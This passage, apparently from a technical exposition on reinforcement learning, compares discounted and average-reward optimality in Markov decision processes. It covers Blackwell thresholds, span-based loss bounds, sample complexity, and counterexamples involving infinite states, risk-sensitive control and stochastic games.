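Suppose two policies both settle into earning 1 per step, but one collects a single extra reward of 5 along the way. Both have a gain of 1, so a designer who measures average reward has no preference between them. Under discounting, the policy with the extra reward is ahead by 5γ^k, where k is the number of steps before that reward arrives. For k = 1,000, the lead is 0.0002 at γ = 0.99 and 4.52 at γ = 0.9999, and it approaches 5 as γ approaches 1. The policies' relative values differ by exactly 5, and a Blackwell-optimal agent will collect the extra reward however far away it is.

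When γ is close enough to one, the agent will not give up any gain (average reward per step) for a one-time reward. Suppose a reward of 5 is available immediately, but taking it lowers all later rewards from 1 to 0.999. The discounted loss is about 0.001/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.999 and 10 at γ = 0.9999. Above about γ = 0.9998, the loss exceeds 5, so the agent declines the immediate reward.

The limit therefore adds a preference that average reward doesn't contain, and this preference is often welcome. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that theorists introduced relative-value optimality because policies with the same gain can earn different rewards before they reach their long-run behaviour. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* calls the average gain "often too asymptotic" as a measure of performance. The added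 preference only breaks ties, so it doesn't reduce the average reward that the designer wants to maximize. It could still be unwelcome if the reward function contains a mistake. For example, a Blackwell-optimal agent will go out of its way to collect a one-off bonus that the designer never meant to offer, even though the bonus doesn't change its average reward.

In episodic tasks, every policy has a gain of zero, so the second term largely determines how policies rank. Dewanto and Gallagher note that level 0 amounts to maximizing total reward. A designer who wants the highest total reward per episode therefore gets it by letting the discount factor approach one, without favoring short episodes as adding a reset and maximizing the gain would.

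Even then, finer preferences can remain. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies both collect a total reward of 2 before the end, so they tie at levels −1 and 0 and differ only at level 1. For instance, one policy might earn 2 immediately while the other earns 1 now and 1 on the next step. Their discounted returns are then 2 and 1+γ. The difference, 1−γ, disappears in the limit but is positive at every discount factor below one, so only the first policy is Blackwell optimal. Discounting therefore adds a preference for earlier reward that is absent from the total, even as the discount factor approaches one.

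Dewanto and Gallagher also write that gain optimality implies Blackwell optimality when every policy keeps returning to every state. This is not true if policies tie on gain. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and B always leads back to A with no reward. In A, the agent can get a reward of 2 and move to B, or get 1.5 and move to B with probability one half, otherwise staying in A. The first policy collects 2 every two steps and the second collects an average of 3 every three steps, so both have a gain of 1, and both keep returning to A and B. Their relative values are 1/2 and 1/3 in A, and −1/2 and −2/3 in B. The first policy has a higher discounted value from both states at every γ between zero and one, by an amount that approaches 1/6 as γ approaches one.

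Small estimation errors can break ties like these. Suppose a learner underestimates the average reward of the policy with the extra 5 by 0.001 per step. At γ = 0.999, the error lowers that policy's estimated discounted return by 1, and the learner still chooses it. At γ = 0.9999, the error lowers the estimate by 10, and the learner chooses the other policy. Raising γ magnifies errors in the gain relative to everything else. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* gives learning algorithms, for any level, whose probability of choosing a wrong policy approaches zero as data accumulates. But it also proves that, at every level, an algorithm can determine when to stop only if a single policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equations.

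Rounding has a similar effect. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that with finite-precision arithmetic, a γ extremely close to one may recover only the first two levels. In the example with returns of 2 and 1+γ, the returns differ by 0.000001 at γ = 0.999999, so a solver accurate to 0.00001 could return either policy. They therefore recommend a discount factor high enough for Blackwell optimality but below a practical ceiling that depends on the implementation.

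### Maximizing the limit and following the maximizers

"Letting γ approach one" can mean two different procedures. The first takes the limit of (1−γ)V_γ for each policy and then chooses the policy with the highest limit, which maximizes the gain. The second finds the best policy at each γ, such as 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999, and examines how that policy changes as γ approaches one. The two procedures can give different answers. With infinitely many policies, a different one could be optimal at each discount factor, and none of these optimal policies need have a high gain.

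In a finite MDP the second procedure always ends at a policy that the first would accept. Above γ̄, the set of optimal deterministic policies no longer changes. Let π be one of them and π′ any rival. Then

$$(1-\gamma)V_\gamma(\pi,s)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)V_\gamma(\pi',s)\qquad\text{for all } \gamma \text{ between } \bar\gamma \text{ and } 1 .$$

The inequality holds for all discount factors close enough to one, so it also holds in the limit, where it becomes g(π,s) ≥ g(π′,s). So π has the highest gain from every state. The converse fails because policies can tie on gain. The policy that collects the extra reward of 5 and the one that doesn't both maximize the limit, but only the first is a limit of maximizers. Both procedures find the same best achievable gain, but the engineer's can exclude some of the policies that achieve it.

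The agreement can extend beyond finite problems under suitable conditions. For a queue that can grow to any length, Kanavetas, Koopmans and Spieksma (2026) state in *To Control or not to Control* that, as the discount factor approaches one, the scaled discounted costs converge to the average cost, the differences in discounted cost between states converge to relative values, and the optimal policies converge to a Blackwell-optimal policy.

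The engineer's procedure works only if *every* discounted optimum above some γ is Blackwell optimal, not just one of them, since a solver may return any of them. Grand-Clément and Petrik show the difference with a single choice among three actions, whose discounted returns are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards. But the third action's return peaks at 1 when γ = 0.75, so a solver could correctly return that action there, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9. Grand-Clément and Petrik found that earlier work had often overlooked this distinction. They define the Blackwell threshold as the discount factor above which all discounted optima are Blackwell optimal, which in this example is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

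## How close to one is close enough

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that every finite MDP has a high enough discount factor, but it does not give the value. A long delay alone can raise that value well above 0.99. Suppose both loops in the two-loop problem take 1,001 steps instead of five, so that the reward of 2 arrives 1,000 steps after the reward of 1 would have. Going right is then better only if 2γ^1000 exceeds 1, so γ must be above about 0.9993, an effective horizon of roughly 1,440 steps. At γ = 0.999 the agent still goes left and earns half of what it could.

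The required horizon grows in proportion to the delay, and it also grows as the two rewards become more alike. In the original five-step loops, if going right paid 1.01 instead of 2, the switch would move from γ ≈ 0.841 to γ ≈ 0.9975. Moving the second reward closer still to 1 can bring the switch arbitrarily close to γ = 1. The number of states therefore cannot determine a safe γ by itself, and any general bound must also assume a limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can differ.

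A designer might want the discounted optimum to be exactly right, or might accept a small loss. Exactly right can mean Blackwell optimal or merely having the highest gain (average reward), and these can require different discount factors. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes a two-state problem in which every policy has a gain of −1. Any γ therefore yields a policy with the highest gain, but discounting selects the Blackwell-optimal policy only when γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909.

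### Bounds on the exact threshold

Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a bound on the Blackwell threshold that makes no assumption about how the states connect. They show that the discount factors at which two policies tie are roots of a polynomial, and that γ = 1 is also a root. If the rewards and probabilities are fractions, the polynomial's coefficients can be scaled to whole numbers, and two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together. The last tie below γ = 1 must therefore be at least some minimum distance from it.

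Take N states, probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, and rewards that are multiples of 1/M with numerators no larger than W. Their result is

$$\gamma_{\text{Blackwell}}<1-\frac{1}{2K^{K/2+2}(L+1)^{K}},\qquad K=2N-1,\quad L=2NW M^{2N}4^{N}.$$

The two-loop problem has nine states, counting each position in a loop, with M = 1 and W = 2. For these values, the formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal answer once 1−γ is below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³². The true threshold is 0.841, so the bound is correct but doesn't help in choosing γ.

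*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) improved the bound and extended the analysis to the intermediate levels of sensitive optimality. Allamigeon and colleagues, including all three, then corrected one of those results, which relied on a published theorem stated without a necessary condition. They also found a much smaller bound by changing two things.

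Comparing only policies that differ in a single state roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. Replacing γ with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ turns the problem into keeping positive roots away from zero, which an elementary argument of Cauchy's does. If a nonzero polynomial in ρ has integer coefficients no larger than H in absolute value, dividing out any factors of ρ leaves a constant term of at least 1 in absolute value. When ρ is positive but below 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than 1 in absolute value and cannot cancel the constant term. Every positive root is therefore at least 1/(2H).

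For whole-number rewards no larger than W in size, the result is

$$\frac{1}{\rho_{\text{Blackwell}}}\ \le\ 4W M^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

The effective horizon is 1 + 1/ρ. For the two-loop problem, this gives 2,017 steps, compared with more than 10¹³¹ from the earlier formula.

With random transitions, any bound of this kind must grow exponentially. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with a family of problems, the simplest of which is a coin-flipping game. The agent can wait, which earns 0, or start an attempt, which earns −1. An attempt succeeds if a coin comes up heads N−1 times in a row, and the agent then earns 1 per step forever. Any tails sends it back to the start. Always trying again has a gain of 1, because some attempt eventually succeeds, while always waiting has a gain of 0.

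Each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2^(N−1). The prize, counted from the start of the attempt, is worth γ^(N−1)/(1−γ). Trying is therefore worthwhile under discounting only if

$$\frac{\gamma^{N-1}}{1-\gamma}>2^{N-1}.$$

With 21 states the effective horizon must exceed a million steps, and with 31 it must exceed a billion. With 60, the threshold for the discount factor is so close to one that double-precision arithmetic has no number between them. Seeking only the highest gain does not weaken this requirement, because the two policies differ in gain. If each advance has probability 1/M instead of 1/2, the required horizon grows like M^(N−1), which matches the upper bound except for its binomial factor.

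The game also shows why an engineer cannot find the threshold by raising γ until performance stops improving. With 21 states, the agent earns nothing at horizons of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 steps, so performance appears to have levelled off before γ reaches the threshold.

Deterministic problems are easier, at least for average reward. Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that the horizon needed for the highest gain is at most proportional to WN³. The corresponding formula from Allamigeon and colleagues gives 961 steps for the two loops. The horizon at the Blackwell threshold can still grow faster than any power of N. For rewards of fixed size, the horizon in known examples grows like exp(c(N log N)^(1/3)), while the upper bound grows like exp(c√N log N), with a different constant c in each. This growth comes from separating policies that already tie on gain, so a designer who cares only about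 average reward can ignore it.

### Accepting a small loss

If a small loss in gain is acceptable, the important quantity is the span, which is the largest relative value minus the smallest. It measures how much more total reward the agent can get by starting in the best state instead of the worst. If the best gain g* is the same from every state, the gain of a policy that is optimal at γ is at most (1−γ) times the span below g*.

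To see why, take a policy π* with gain g* and relative value h. In each state, h equals the expected reward minus g*, plus the expected h of the next state. The expected reward at time t therefore exceeds g* by exactly the expected fall in h during that step. Adding up these differences with discounting gives

$$V_\gamma(\pi^*,s)=\frac{g^*}{1-\gamma}+h(s)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)].$$

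The weights (1−γ)γ^(t−1) add up to one, so the last term is a weighted average of relative values and cannot exceed h(s) by more than the span, sp(h). The discounted return of π* is therefore at least g*/(1−γ) − sp(h) from every state. Boone proves the same inequality by averaging running totals.

A discount-optimal policy π_γ does at least as well as π* from every state, so its return is also at least this large everywhere. Averaged over the states that π_γ itself visits in the long run, its return is g(π_γ)/(1−γ), by the identity of Naik and colleagues. Multiplying by 1−γ gives

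$$g(\pi_\gamma)\ \ge\ g^*-(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h).$$

In the two-loop problem, the relative values of always going right range from 0.8, just before the reward of 2, down to −2.4, just inside the left loop, where an agent must take four unrewarded steps before it can choose again. The span is 3.2. At γ = 0.8, the bound on the loss is 0.64, and the actual loss is 0.2. At γ = 0.95, the bound is only 0.16. Taking the left loop would lose 0.2, which exceeds this bound, so the discounted optimum must be to go right. The same reasoning holds for every γ above 0.9375.

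The formula can fail without the condition on g*. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step forever or take 5 now and end up in a dead end that gives no reward. The best gain is 1 before the dead end and 0 inside it. Under the policy of staying, both states have relative value zero, so the span is zero and the formula would imply no loss at any γ. But at γ = 0.7, staying is worth only 3.33, so the agent takes the 5.

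Boone's threshold covers such cases too. For each policy with a lower gain than the best, we divide its shortfall in gain by the sum of its span and the best policy's span. The discounted optimum has the highest gain whenever 1−γ is below the smallest of these ratios. In the dead-end problem the ratio is 1/5, which gives the exact threshold of 0.8. In the two-loop problem the left policy has a span of 2.6, so the ratio is 0.2/5.8. To compute the threshold, we must know the gain and span of every inferior policy.

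For the two loops, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Basis of the guarantee | Property guaranteed | Effective horizon, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Blackwell optimality | 6.3 |
| Span bound | Highest gain | 16 |
| Boone | Highest gain | 29 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, deterministic case | Highest gain | 961 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | Blackwell optimality | 2,017 |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | Blackwell optimality | about 6 × 10¹³¹ |

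The guarantees that work with a shorter horizon require knowing gains and spans, which a designer usually learns only by solving the problem. If the designer knows only the number of states and the size and precision of the data, the available guarantees need a longer horizon.

The span can be bounded from above without solving the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most the diameter, which is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for the worst pair of states. Suppose the controller of a data centre can bring it from any condition to any other within 500 steps on average. The span is then at most 500, and a horizon of 50,000 steps (γ = 0.99998) keeps the loss to at most 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.99 the bound allows a loss of 5 per step, which is more than the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing, though the agent may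 still do well.

In the coin-flipping game with 21 states, an agent that persists until it wins earns about 3.1 million less in total than if it had started at the prize. This difference is the span. If the agent's horizon is below about a million steps, it waits forever and loses everything it could have earned, so tolerating a small loss does not solve the problem.

*Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (Kakade, 2001) gives an older bound on the average reward of a discounted optimum. It compares the discount factor with the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the chance of being in each state hardly depends on where the agent started. If the horizon is much longer than the mixing time, most of the discounted weight falls on steps at which the starting state no longer matters. A small span is a weaker requirement than fast mixing. Zurek and Chen (2026),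 in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, note that the span never exceeds a constant times a uniform mixing time. But the span can also be small when the agent never mixes. In the two-loop problem, an agent in a deterministic loop never mixes because its starting point fixes its position forever, yet the span is only 3.2.

### A reward that rises with the discount factor

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising γ can fail "regardless of how close the discount factor is to one". Their example has three states. From state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, and either action gives a reward of −1. From state 2, it can return to state 1 for a reward of γ, or move to state 3, where the task ends, for a reward of −1. The two policies that matter both move from state 1 to state 2.

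| Choice in state 2 | Discounted return from state 1 | Discounted return from state 2 | Total return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back | −1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Leave | −1−γ | −1 | −2 |

Going back has the higher discounted return at every γ between 0 and 1. Each lap, however, has a total reward of γ−1, which is negative, so an agent that circles forever accumulates an unlimited loss. (The paper's introduction names leaving as the discounted optimum, but its own table of returns shows that it is going back.)

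The reward for going back is γ itself, so whoever raises the discount factor also changes the task. Suppose we fix that reward at 0.99. An agent in state 2 that plans to leave on its next visit compares −1 for leaving now with 0.99 + γ(−1−γ) for one more lap. Leaving is better when

$$\gamma^2+\gamma>1.99,$$

which holds for γ above about 0.9967, or a horizon of about 300 steps. The gain and relative value explain the number. Circling loses 0.005 per step on average, which comes to 1.5 over 300 steps, and starting just before the positive reward is worth about 0.5. Circling is then worth −1, the same as leaving.

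For any fixed reward c slightly below 1, the agent leaves once the horizon exceeds about 3/(1−c) steps. Setting c equal to γ puts this threshold at about three times the engineer's horizon. Tripling the horizon would solve the task if c stayed fixed, but in the example c rises with γ, so the new threshold is again about three times the new horizon.

Two statements are easy to confuse here:

- For every finite problem, there is a discount factor below one that works.
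- There is a discount factor below one that works for every finite problem.

By Blackwell's theorem, every finite MDP has some γ below 1 that is close enough. No single γ is close enough for all of them, because for any γ, the example of Yin and colleagues supplies a problem in which it fails. Lengthening the delay in the two-loop problem would show the same thing. This is a useful warning against trusting a default such as 0.99. But it doesn't show that raising γ is futile in a particular environment. That would require a single problem in which every γ fails, and no finite MDP has this property. Yin and colleagues also point out that their performance bound becomes infinite when an agent can circle forever, but an infinite upper bound on the loss is not evidence that a loss occurs.

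They propose assigning a value to the end of the task. In the example, if state 3 has a value of 2/γ, leaving is optimal under discounting at every γ. But a badly chosen value can cause the same problem. In a deterministic task that gives a reward of 1 on every step until it ends, such as balancing a pole, the discounted ranking agrees with the ranking by total reward if the final state's value is below 1/(1−γ), and reverses if it is above. At γ = 0.99, a final value of 101 would make it optimal to drop the pole as soon as possible.

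### What a high discount factor costs

Policy iteration, like value iteration, takes more computation as the effective horizon grows. It computes the exact values of the current policy, switches to any better actions those values reveal, and repeats. With N states and A actions, it takes at most on the order of NA log(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ) steps, according to a bound by Scherrer that Zurek and Chen cite. This bound grows slightly faster than the horizon.

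For a fixed γ, policy iteration takes at most a polynomial number of steps in the numbers of states and actions. When γ can vary with the problem, it can take exponentially many steps in the number of states, according to a recent proof cited in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026).

Linear programming avoids this growth when the rewards and probabilities are known exactly. Its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, and even for the extreme discount factors in Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound, that number grows only about as fast as N². In the two-loop problem, γ needs about 132 digits, which is a lot for such a small task, but linear programming takes far fewer than 10¹³² operations. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for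 finding Blackwell-optimal policies in any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities can be written as fractions.

The worst deterministic cases may also be rare. Asadi and colleagues let an adversary choose the rewards and then add a little random noise to each. They run policy iteration at γ = 1−e^(−k) for successive values of k, restarting as γ rises, and prove that the expected running time is polynomial for both discounted and average reward. Their result covers deterministic two-player games, which include deterministic MDPs. It does not extend to random transitions, where an earlier result shows that policy iteration can take longer than any polynomial bound even with noise. The coin-flipping game suggests why noise in the rewards is not enough. Its difficulty lies in the probabilities, so raising the price of an attempt from 1 to 1.1 increases the required horizon by only about a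 tenth.

Learning adds a cost in data. Zurek and Chen study a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. The learner draws equally many samples for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated problem. To get within ε of the best discounted return with a failure probability of at most δ, it needs a number of samples of order

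$$\frac{NA\,\log(NA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

Going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number of samples needed by a thousand. The comparison is somewhat unfair because returns also become ten times larger, which makes the same ε a stricter requirement. If the permitted error per step stays the same, the number of samples grows only tenfold.

Even this overstates the difficulty for a designer who wants average reward, because a discounted error of ε′ adds only (1−γ)ε′ to the loss in gain. A higher γ therefore allows a less accurate solution. Dewanto and Gallagher report a lemma of Jin and Sidford in which, for a suitable γ, a gain within ε of the best corresponds to a discounted return within ε/(3(1−γ)) of the best. At γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the discounted return can be about 3.3 below the best.

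Let H be the span plus one. We can keep the loss in gain near ε by setting 1−γ near ε/H and accepting a discounted error near H. Apart from the logarithm, the formula then gives NAH/ε³, the order that Wang and colleagues reached in 2022. Zurek and Chen prove that NAH/ε² is enough, which is a hundred times fewer samples at ε = 0.01 if constants are ignored. Fewer samples are enough because the best returns in a problem with a small span never differ between states by more than twice the span, however high γ is, while the general formula allows for differences as large as 1/(1−γ). A matching lower bound shows that no method that fixes its sample numbers in advance can improve on NAH/ε² by more than a constant factor across all such problems.

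Other learning settings show the same dependence on span. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reduces average-reward problems with uncertain transition probabilities to discounted ones, and finds that the span of the robust problem determines how much data is needed. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) uses a similar reduction to learn from a fixed set of past data. The main term in its bound on the loss grows with the square root of the span and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

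Zurek and Chen's span-based result requires an upper bound on the span to choose γ, though they cite work that removes this requirement but adds logarithmic factors. They also prove that a learner can solve the estimated average-reward problem directly, without a discount, using on the order of NAD/ε² samples up to a logarithmic factor, where D is the diameter. This method doesn't require knowing D in advance. Since the span can be much smaller than the diameter, a well-chosen discount can still give the stronger guarantee.

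## Problems in which the limit fails

Blackwell's theorem applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions. A simple stopping problem shows what can happen with infinitely many states. At each stage n, starting from 1, an agent can either wait, which earns nothing and leads to stage n+1, or stop, which earns 1−1/n per step forever. There are only two actions but infinitely many stages, so there are infinitely many policies.

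### The agent that never stops

Stopping at stage n has a discounted return from stage 1 of

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,n-1}}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

From stage 2 on, waiting one more stage multiplies this return by γn²/(n²−1), which exceeds 1 when n² is below the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The agent should therefore wait until n reaches the square root of the effective horizon.

| γ | Best stage to stop | Gain | Discounted return × (1−γ) |
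|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

(In each row, the next stage ties with the one shown.)

Every policy in the table is good, and they get better as γ rises. The value limit holds because the scaled return approaches 1, the least upper bound on the available gains. But the policy limit fails because the stopping stage grows without bound and the policies converge to "never stop", which earns zero.

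The proof for finite problems fails here at its last step. Stopping at stage n ties with stopping at stage n+1 when γ = 1−1/n². These values of γ approach 1 but never reach it, so there is no largest value at which a tie occurs, and no range of discount factors just below 1 in which the ranking stays fixed.

With a fixed γ, the agent loses only about √(1−γ) of gain here. But if γ rises while the agent is still waiting, and 1/(1−γ) stays above n², the agent always prefers to wait a little longer and never earns anything.

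*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a version in which stopping at step n gives a reward of 1−1/n only once. An agent with m steps to live should wait until the last one, so an agent that lives forever never stops. Hutter sums this up as "immortal agents are lazy". Planning over a short moving window has the same result. An agent that looks two steps ahead would get slightly more reward by stopping at the next step than by stopping now, so it waits, and then it makes the same plan again. A fixed γ avoids this repeated postponement, because if the best plan at step 1 is to stop at step 10, stopping is still the best choice when the agent reaches step 10.

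The value limit can also fail, even with a single agent. In an example from Hutter, rewards come in runs of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The state only tracks the time step. The running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The scaled discounted return also keeps swinging as γ approaches one, but only between about 0.497 and 0.503, because discounting smooths the transitions between runs. If the agent can choose at the start between this stream and a steady 0.5 per step, its best choice changes every time the effective horizon doubles. Neither the value nor the policy converges, which cannot happen in a finite MDP.

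### Conditions for infinite state spaces

Many problems with infinitely many states, such as queues and inventories, do behave well. The standard theorem deals with costs to be minimized. Let v_γ(x) be the lowest discounted cost from state x, fix a reference state x₀, and let h_γ(x) = v_γ(x) − v_γ(x₀). Subtracting γv_γ(x₀) from both sides of the Bellman equation gives

$$(1-\gamma)v_\gamma(x_0)+h_\gamma(x)=\min_a\big[c(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,h_\gamma(x')\big].$$

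The theorem needs four conditions as γ approaches one:

- The scaled cost (1−γ)v_γ(x₀) stays bounded. This excludes a queue that grows forever under every policy when the cost is its length.
- No state is better than x₀ by more than a fixed amount K, so h_γ(x) ≥ −K. This excludes an endless supply of ever better positions.
- Each h_γ(x) stays below some finite b(x) that does not depend on γ. This excludes dead ends. A state that costs 0.1 per step more than necessary forever has a relative cost of about 0.1/(1−γ), which grows without limit.
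- Costs, transitions and action sets are regular enough that a best action exists and a limit of best actions is still best. This excludes a menu of actions that cost 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with no cheapest one.

*Average Continuous Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2008) states the first three conditions in this form for a continuous-time problem. The stopping problem violates the second condition if the cost is defined as 1 minus the reward. Starting at a very late stage instead of stage 1 then lowers the total discounted cost by about 18 at γ = 0.99 and 198 at γ = 0.9999.

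Under these conditions, we can choose discount factors approaching one along which the first term tends to a constant ρ, and obtain a function h that satisfies

$$\rho+h(x)\ \ge\ \min_a\big[c(x,a)+\mathbb{E}\,h(x')\big].$$

A policy that takes the minimizing action incurs a total cost of at most Tρ + h(x) + K over T steps, because the h terms cancel between steps, leaving only the first and last. Dividing by T shows that its long-run average cost is at most ρ. No policy can do better, since the scaled discounted cost of a policy never exceeds its long-run average cost in the limit. So the value limit and a form of the policy limit both hold. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg et al., 2012) also shows how discount-optimal actions approximate average-optimal ones. It adds that under every sufficient condition then known, the best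 average cost was the same from every starting state.

Later work varies the bounds. *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2020) lets relative costs grow with the state, as long as the same weight function limits their growth at every discount factor. *On the Optimality Equation for Average Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2016) studies when the inequality becomes an equation and applies the result to inventory control. A shop can usually get from one stock level to another at a finite cost, which is roughly the condition set by the bounds on h_γ.

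The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that fails them deserves a closer look, but discounting won't necessarily mislead there. *On the Minimum Pair Approach for Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes a process without any choices that is certain to end up in state 0, although the expected time to get there is infinite. If every other state costs 1 per step, the average cost is still zero, and the only policy is optimal at every γ. But the relative costs grow without bound, so the vanishing-discount method does not apply, as *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) notes.

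Another kind of condition concerns only the values. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, reports a theorem of Lehrer and Sorin for a single agent with bounded rewards. The best T-step averages converge uniformly over all starting states if and only if the scaled discounted values do, and the limits are equal. The stopping problem meets this condition, so the convergence of its values does not reveal the problem with its policies. Accepting a near-optimal policy avoids that problem. Stopping at stage 100 comes within 0.01 of the best gain, and finding this policy does not require taking a limit of policies.

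### Discounts that change with age

Hutter drops states altogether and asks when discounting and averaging agree on an arbitrary stream of rewards between 0 and 1. The weights γ_k on successive steps can be any non-increasing sequence with a finite sum. With Γ_k for the sum of the weights from step k onwards, the discounted value at step k is

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i r_i .$$

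The limit in question is different from Blackwell's. The weights stay fixed and the agent grows older, so k goes to infinity.

If the discounted value V_k and the running average both converge, they converge to the same number. Whether one converges when the other does depends on Γ_k/γ_k, a measure of the horizon at age k. V_k converges whenever the average does if this ratio grows at least in proportion to k, and the average converges whenever V_k does if the ratio grows at most in proportion to k.

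| Weight on step k | Horizon at step k | Convergent average guarantees convergent V_k | Convergent V_k guarantees convergent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^k | 1/(1−γ) | no | yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k+1 | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln²k) | about k ln k | yes | no |

Ordinary discounting fails in the first direction because its horizon never grows. If runs of 1s and 0s alternate with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the average tends to 1/2, but the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon, so V_k keeps swinging between 0 and 1. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon spans more and more runs, and V_k tends to 1/2. For the doubling runs, V_k has no limit even with these weights, but the weights in the last row, which decay still more slowly, give a V_k of 1/2 although the average has no limit.

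Hutter recommends the quadratic weights because they need no preset time scale and the agent's plans stay consistent as it ages. But the theorems compare the discounted and average scores of a single reward stream, so they do not show that the policy with the best discounted score also has the best average. In the stopping problem, quadratic weights make stopping at stage n worth (n−1)/n² from stage 1. This is largest at n = 2, so the agent stops there and earns 0.5 per step forever. V_k and the average then both equal 0.5, although averages close to 1 were available. The agent's horizon would have grown later, but it made an irreversible choice while its horizon was short. Hutter cites guarantees of good long-run behaviour for such weights in ergodic MDPs, where no choice is irreversible in this way.

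Theory for agents in arbitrary environments often assumes a bounded horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, this number is the same at every time step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results beyond geometric discounting only to weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence. This restriction keeps the horizon bounded and excludes quadratic weights.

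### Goals that penalize risk

A finite MDP can also defeat Blackwell's theorem if the designer cares about risk. Risk-sensitive control replaces the expected total cost E[S] with

$$\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta S}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}[S]+\frac{\theta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(S),$$

where a positive θ expresses aversion to risk and the approximation is good when θ is small. Discounting multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, which multiplies its mean by γ^t but its variance by γ^(2t). Later risks therefore count for less than later averages do, as if the agent's risk aversion had fallen from θ to θγ^t.

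The ordinary value limit fails as a result. Suppose each step's cost is independent and normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The undiscounted criterion gives μ + θσ²/2 per step. The discounted criterion, scaled by 1−γ, gives

$$\mu+\frac{\theta\sigma^2}{2(1+\gamma)},$$

which tends to μ + θσ²/4. Half of the penalty for risk is missing even in the limit.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, propose a fix. Let w_γ(θ) be the best discounted value at risk aversion θ. They use the difference w_γ(θ) − γw_γ(γθ), which isolates the first step's contribution, instead of scaling the whole value. In the example, this difference equals μ + θσ²/2 exactly. In finite MDPs, it converges to the correct average under two mixing conditions. The next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs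 must overlap, and after some number of steps, the probability of being in any given state from one starting state must be at most a fixed multiple of the probability from any other.

The policy limit needs a similar correction, because the best discounted policy generally changes with time, while a best policy for the average need not. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* gives an example with three states. Every second step, the agent chooses between an action with no immediate cost, which leads to a cost of 8 with probability 0.5, and an action that costs 1 and reduces that probability to 0.1. (The original adds small probabilities of other moves to satisfy the mixing conditions.) The expected costs are 4 and 1.8, so a risk-neutral agent chooses the second action. The worst-case costs are 8 and 9, so a risk-averse agent with θ above about 1.61 prefers the first.

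At θ = 3, the free action is therefore best for the long-run average. Under discounting, the agent's effective risk aversion starts at 3 and falls below 1.61 after about 62 steps at γ = 0.99, or 622 steps at γ = 0.999. The optimal discounted policy takes the free action until then and the action that costs 1 from then on. No fixed rule is optimal at any γ, so no policy is Blackwell optimal in the ordinary sense.

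*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* states a modified property that still holds. For each step n, there is a threshold for γ above which the rule that the discounted optimal policy uses at step n is optimal for the average if followed forever. The threshold depends on n. At γ = 0.99, the rule for step 0 is correct but the rule for step 100 is wrong. An engineer who waits for the discounted policy to settle on one rule and then keeps that rule will get the wrong action at every γ. Bäuerle and colleagues note that with infinitely many states, the optimal policy may never settle on one rule.

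### Two players with opposite interests

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players influence the rewards and the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The value at γ is the scaled discounted return that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding.

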